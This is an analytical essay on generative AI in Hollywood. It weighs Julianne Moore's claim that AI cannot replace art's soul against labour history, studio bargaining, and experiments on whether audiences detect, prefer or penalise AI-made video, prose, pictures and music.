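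The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between technological determinism and the view that society always controls technology. He argued that people can shape a new technology fairly easily, but that it gains "momentum" and becomes harder to change as companies buy equipment, train staff and build their plans around it. Netflix's purchase of InterPositive and Disney's private models are investments of this kind. If Hughes is right, Moore's prediction that Hollywood will lose a fight against AI was less true in 2026 than it will be later, which is an argument for bargaining early.

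The best case for adapting holds even if Hollywood could keep AI out. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey showed in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that guilds and rulers in pre-industrial Europe often blocked machines that threatened workers' jobs. Resistance failed in Britain during the Industrial Revolution largely because the government sided with the factory owners, even sending troops against the Luddites, who were smashing textile machines. Frey thought that successful resistance had kept earlier societies poor, and that mechanisation eventually made most people much better off. On this view, Hollywood might win its fight and regret it, if other countries' film industries learned to make better or cheaper films with AI.

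That is a serious argument, but many of the workers the machines displaced did not live to see the gains. Frey accepted that they had good reason to resist and wanted governments to help people who lose out. Cheaper films also may not benefit the public as much as cheaper cloth did. People who could afford only one shirt were better off with two, but Netflix subscribers already have more to watch than they have time for. They would gain more from better films than from five times as many.

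Moore's advice to work with AI can be good for an individual performer but bad for performers as a group. In the invented example, a performer who refuses with only 20 others loses the job and changes nothing. If she expects so few to join her, it makes sense for her to sign, even though all 100 performers would be better off if they refused together.

### Fighting AI and working with it

Companies and unions often both fight AI and work with it, though Moore presented the two as alternatives. Shortly before Disney announced its deal to license characters to OpenAI, it sent a letter demanding that Google stop using Disney's work without permission. It had sent a similar letter to Character.AI, a chatbot company, which corrected the problem soon afterwards, according to Iger. The letters probably helped Disney sell the licence, since few companies will pay for something they can take for free.

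Gadot's lawyers could bargain for limits because she might have turned down *Bitcoin*, and the producers had a reason to accept them because she was willing to make it. In their 2023 strike, actors also sought terms for using AI, not a ban. Kilmer's daughter Mercedes made a similar case for taking part early, saying her father had wanted to establish "a structure for compensation" before the laws were written.

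These cases also count against Moore's claim that opposition breeds opposition. The studios kept negotiating over AI after the 2023 strikes, and in 2026 they accepted stronger limits on it without another actors' strike. We can't be sure that the 2023 actors' strike caused those concessions, but it did not prevent them.

The case of Tilly Norwood better supports Moore's view. After actors condemned the character and called for a boycott of any agency that signed it, Particle6 released a song answering the critics and then announced a feature film. The outrage gave Norwood publicity that a small company could not easily have bought. But the actors demanded that the industry shun the character altogether, which left Particle6 little to negotiate about. The studios, by contrast, could give the union some of what it wanted and still use AI.

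Nolan can refuse to use generative AI on his own films because studios want him badly enough to accept his methods. A concept artist at Disney doesn't have that power. Disney has already chosen the software, so her influence over how the company uses her drawings depends on whether she and her colleagues can bargain together.

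## Can AI replace what Moore calls the soul of art?

Moore was right that AI can't give a work a human origin, but that is true almost by definition, and it doesn't mean artists are safe. In experiments, people often couldn't tell AI's work from human work, and sometimes preferred AI's. They liked a work slightly less when they believed a machine had made it. None of these experiments used a feature film, so they are a better guide to prose, pictures and short clips than to cinema.

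### From art to fear

The end of Moore's answer contains a short argument:

1. True art comes from the soul.
2. Nothing technical can recreate the soul.
3. So AI can never replace the source of true art.
4. So there "really isn't anything to fear".

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth also requires that the people who pay artists will pay only for true art. SlashFilm rejected that assumption when it objected that studios put profit first.

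A streaming service might agree that only a human composer's music has soul. But if it can generate a track for a cookery programme for $10 instead of paying a composer $5,000, and viewers keep watching either way, it has little reason to spend the extra money.

Art could suffer too. Many composers and actors live on routine jobs while they make the work they care about. If AI takes those jobs, fewer of them will be able to afford to keep making art.

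The word "true" also makes Moore's claim impossible to test by audience reaction. If a generated film made a whole cinema cry, she could reply that it wasn't true art because it had no soul. Her claim therefore offers no basis for predicting what people will watch or what studios will buy.

### What "replace" could mean

Moore's claim that AI can never replace the soul has three plausible readings:

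- AI's work has no human origin.
- Audiences can tell AI's work from human work.
- Audiences or employers won't accept AI's work, even if they can't tell.

The first is true by definition of anything software makes entirely by itself. Leo Tolstoy's theory of art explains why it might matter. In *What Is Art?*, he argued that an artist passes on a feeling he has lived through. On theories like this, according to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, AI can't make art because it has no felt emotion to pass on.

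But almost all film work involves a person. When a film uses AI, someone still writes the request, throws away the bad results and decides where the shot goes. Moore said the soul is in everyone who creates, so she presumably thought that a director who uses AI can still put soul into the film. That explains how she could recommend the technology without contradicting herself. It also means that a studio can learn almost nothing from the first reading about which jobs it can hand to software.

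The other two readings are claims about how people behave, so experiments can test them.

### Can audiences tell?

Air Mail quoted Moore's remark that nothing technical could recreate the soul and replied, "Except, of course, they already have." Its example was "Where Your Warmth Begins" by Sienna Rose, a neo-soul singer who does not exist. In January the singer and actor Selena Gomez used the song in an Instagram post of photos from the Golden Globes. She removed the song after commenters pointed out that Rose was not real.

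A generated song was evidently good enough for a professional singer to choose. This shows that a song can appeal to a professional without having a soul, but not that a machine recreated one. The episode also partly supports Moore, because some listeners noticed and the song was taken down.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, measured how often people can tell AI-generated video from real footage. They showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The clips were 8 to 12 seconds long, and viewers could replay them as often as they liked. None of the viewers had worked professionally in AI, computer graphics or video. Three programs made the AI clips. Google's Veo 3 worked from a written description alone, LTX Video animated a still image, and Wan VACE extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame.

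Viewers correctly judged whether footage was real or AI 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They identified 79% of the animated stills as AI, but only 43% of Veo 3's clips. They were right about Veo 3's film scenes 55% of the time, though that figure comes from only two clips. They also mistook 36% of the real footage for AI.

The designers who made the AI clips had picked the best of several attempts, so the clips were better than the software's typical output, but a studio would also pick its best attempts. A feature film is a harder test because it has sound and gives viewers two hours to notice that a face has changed. But a studio can generate just a few seconds and put them between real shots, and many viewers would probably not notice.

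In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a much larger test with 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and 11,123 people guessed which were which. The median score was again 60%, and the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both AI-generated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers and found that people tended to think a human had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human work 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human work 55% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures.

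Even among the people most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite and believed that a person had made it. Some of them may have reasoned, much as Moore did, that a person must have made a picture that moved them. If so, their choices show how unreliable that reasoning is. But Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the preference or the belief came first, because people named a favourite after making all their guesses and may have preferred pictures they already thought were human-made. The blog's readers also aren't typical of the public, and they looked at still images with no plot or performance.

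*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people heard pairs of songs, one by a human and one from the AI service Suno. Listeners picked out Suno's song more reliably when the two songs were similar. This suggests that cinema audiences may have trouble detecting AI, since they have no human version of the film to compare it with.

### Which do they prefer?

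People might enjoy human work more even when they can't tell which work is human. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this with prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. In their study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

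The writers strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of nearly eight to one on quality, while the general readers leaned towards the AI passages. The researchers then further trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this training, the writers preferred the AI's passage on quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70% of the time. Both groups were even more likely to choose the AI's passage as the closer match to the author's style.

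This is strong evidence against the idea that readers can sense a missing soul, at least over a page or two. Trained readers could do so at first, but they seem to have been detecting clichés and other habits that the software largely lost after extra training.

A defender of Moore has two good replies. First, the human writers were imitating other people, so the test left out much of what she probably meant by soul, which is that an artist has something of their own to express. Second, the software improved because it was trained on the novelists' books, so any soul that readers found in its prose may have come from the novelists. Even then, someone else could sell that prose without paying the novelists unless a contract or court required it.

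The low price makes this more worrying. The median cost of training a version of GPT-4o on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the editing needed to turn raw text into a book, which could cost far more. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models of the time couldn't keep a long story coherent without human help. A screenplay has to stay coherent for about two hours, so writing a good 450-word passage is only a small part of the job. But all three models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably do more of that job.

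Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz that found a weaker preference for AI writing. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI-written passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

An experiment with music gives Moore more support. In MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say*, 152 people heard instrumental tracks meant to calm or energise them. Suno had generated half, and composers at the company Myndstream had written the rest. Listeners often said they preferred the AI's tracks, but the human ones were better at producing the intended feeling. If the same is true of film scores, a studio that only asks test audiences which music they like could miss this strength of human composers.

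By contrast, the review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reports a test in which 88 people watched video with human or AI-generated music. Their pupils widened more with the AI music, but they didn't find it more pleasant. The pieces also differed in composition and production quality, so the result may reflect those particular pieces rather than whether a person or AI made them.

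### Do people mind once they know?

Human artists may have an advantage that a blind test can't detect, if people care who made a work. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans examined this in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In the first, 1,342 people each read one of six poems by ChatGPT about impermanence, regret or memory. The researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that a poet had. Everyone then rated it from 1 to 7 for quality, creativity and enjoyment.

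Across all 16 experiments, learning that AI was involved lowered readers' ratings by an average of 6.2%. Berg calls the penalty "incredibly 'sticky'" in Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it, including giving the AI human traits and presenting the writing as a collaboration with a person.

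The penalty is persistent but small. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. In the second experiment, according to the study's *Online Appendix*, the label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity. A producer who could halve the cost of a film might well accept a penalty that small.

Readers seem to have rated the writing lower partly because they thought it took less effort. In one experiment with prose, the penalty disappeared and even reversed once the researchers adjusted for perceived effort. This adjustment can't prove what caused the ratings, but the result fits Deborah's view in *Hacks* that doing the work is part of what makes a joke worth having.

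What people believe about who made a work can also change how they experience it. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when told that a piece was composed by AI than when told that the same piece was composed by a human, whether or not the label was correct. The effect may be weaker in cinema, where the film supplies the story.

These results give performers and writers a practical reason to want labels on AI-generated work, since audiences can't penalize it for being AI-generated if they don't know that it is. They also suggest that companies wouldn't disclose their use of AI if they had a choice. But the penalty may not last. Most of the evidence for it in fiction and poetry comes from 2023 and 2024, when generated writing was still a novelty. *Minds Versus Codes* (2026) found that AI-driven advertisements stirred at least as much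 emotion as human-led ones. Viewers who had doubted that AI could be emotionally authentic changed their minds after seeing some. Advertisements are much closer to films than poems are, though people may expect less sincerity from advertisements.

### Yang and Benjamin's "aura"

In *当AI进入片场，电影开始失去幕后*, an essay for the Chinese edition of Fast Company, Ivy Yang (2026) argues that Moore's appeal to the soul was defensive. Yang suggests that this "romantic" defence resonated because the film industry senses a threat to its power. Generative AI could change who gets to make films, who gives the orders on set and which works a festival treats as legitimate. That may explain why people liked Moore's remark, but her claim could still be true even if it was defensive.

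Yang uses a 1936 essay on mechanical copying by the German philosopher Walter Benjamin to explain what AI changes. Benjamin used "aura" to mean the presence an artwork has because it exists in one place and has its own history, like an altarpiece in the chapel it was painted for. A photograph can show what the altarpiece looks like but lacks that presence, so he thought aura would wither as copies spread.

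Yang writes that an ordinary film records something that happened, because an actor once stood in front of a camera, while generative AI assembles a convincing moment that never took place. On this view, Moore's "soul" is the trace of a person who was there, which is a more definite meaning than she gave it. That would help explain why people value the same words or music less when they believe no person made them.

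However, Benjamin's argument also applies to film stars like Moore. He thought screen actors had already lost their aura because they perform in fragments for a machine rather than a live audience, and that studios built up the cult of the movie star to compensate. Cinema has done well in the ninety years since, so if he was right, the lack of an aura won't by itself stop audiences from accepting AI.

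Yang's view is quite close to Moore's. In the essay, Yang concludes that once images cost almost nothing to generate, a creator's understanding of human experience and ability to give a frame "soul" will be what is scarce. Yang also expects AI to let people make ambitious films without expensive equipment or a large crew.

### Leung and Cotillard

The Hong Kong actor Tony Leung shared Moore's view of art but was more worried about AI. He spoke to AFP and The Hollywood Reporter on 19 June 2026 while president of the main jury at the Shanghai International Film Festival, according to The Star's *'There's no soul'* (2026). Leung called AI a "double-edged sword" that saves time and money before and after filming. But he said "a lot of people have lost their jobs" and that AI's work involves no creativity: "It's just calculations … there's no soul." AsiaOne's *Tony Leung thinks use of AI in film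 industry is 'double-edged sword'* (2026) also reports that he expects AI to be used in "mainstream movies, the popcorn ones", because it makes them easier and cheaper to produce.

Leung therefore accepted that AI has no soul and that people were losing work to it anyway. His position is more coherent than Moore's because it doesn't assume the soul will protect anyone's job. He was also more cautious about AI. Moore said never, but a few days earlier Leung had said that AI "still" has no soul "now", according to 中国电影报道's *梁朝伟任金爵奖评委称AI尚无灵魂* (2026), which leaves open whether it might have one later.

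The director Maggie Gyllenhaal had a more practical reason for choosing a human performance. She tried AI video generation on a short film about Marilyn Monroe and gave it up because "it fundamentally did not work", as CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film* (2026) reports. The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film* (2026) adds that she found that the human performance she already had was enough. She rejected AI because of its results, which better software could change.

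Some experimental evidence suggests that synthetic acting falls short. In *Synthetically Expressive*, Du, Keegan and colleagues (2025) had a computer-generated character deliver one-minute emotional monologues with real or synthetic voices and gestures. Virtual reality improved how people perceived the natural combinations of voice and gesture but not the synthetic ones, which widened the gap. The difference would presumably be harder to notice in a film on a flat screen. The character also had no scene partner or story, so the experiment tested only a small part of what an actor does.

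The French actor Marion Cotillard, who won an Oscar for playing Édith Piaf, defended Moore's view at the San Sebastián film festival on 24 September. She said she was reassured that AI actors perform "like potatoes" for now, but would be very afraid the day one moved her. Noovo Info's *L’actrice Marion Cotillard confie sa «peur» d’être émue par «un acteur IA»* (2026) quotes her in French. According to Europa Press' *Cotillard, que protagoniza 'Milo', confiesa que sentirá "mucho miedo"* (2026), she tries to spot AI whenever she can and teaches her children to do the same. She also wondered whether an AI would one day remove her from the screen.

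Cotillard believed as firmly as Moore that nothing could replace "a beating heart" and a soul that has lived through a life. But she added that this experience gives an actor's emotions their quality and determines how they affect people. This is a prediction about audiences as well as a belief about where art comes from, so it could prove false. If a synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood ever moved her, Cotillard could still believe that it had no soul, but she could no longer assume that audiences would notice the lack of one.
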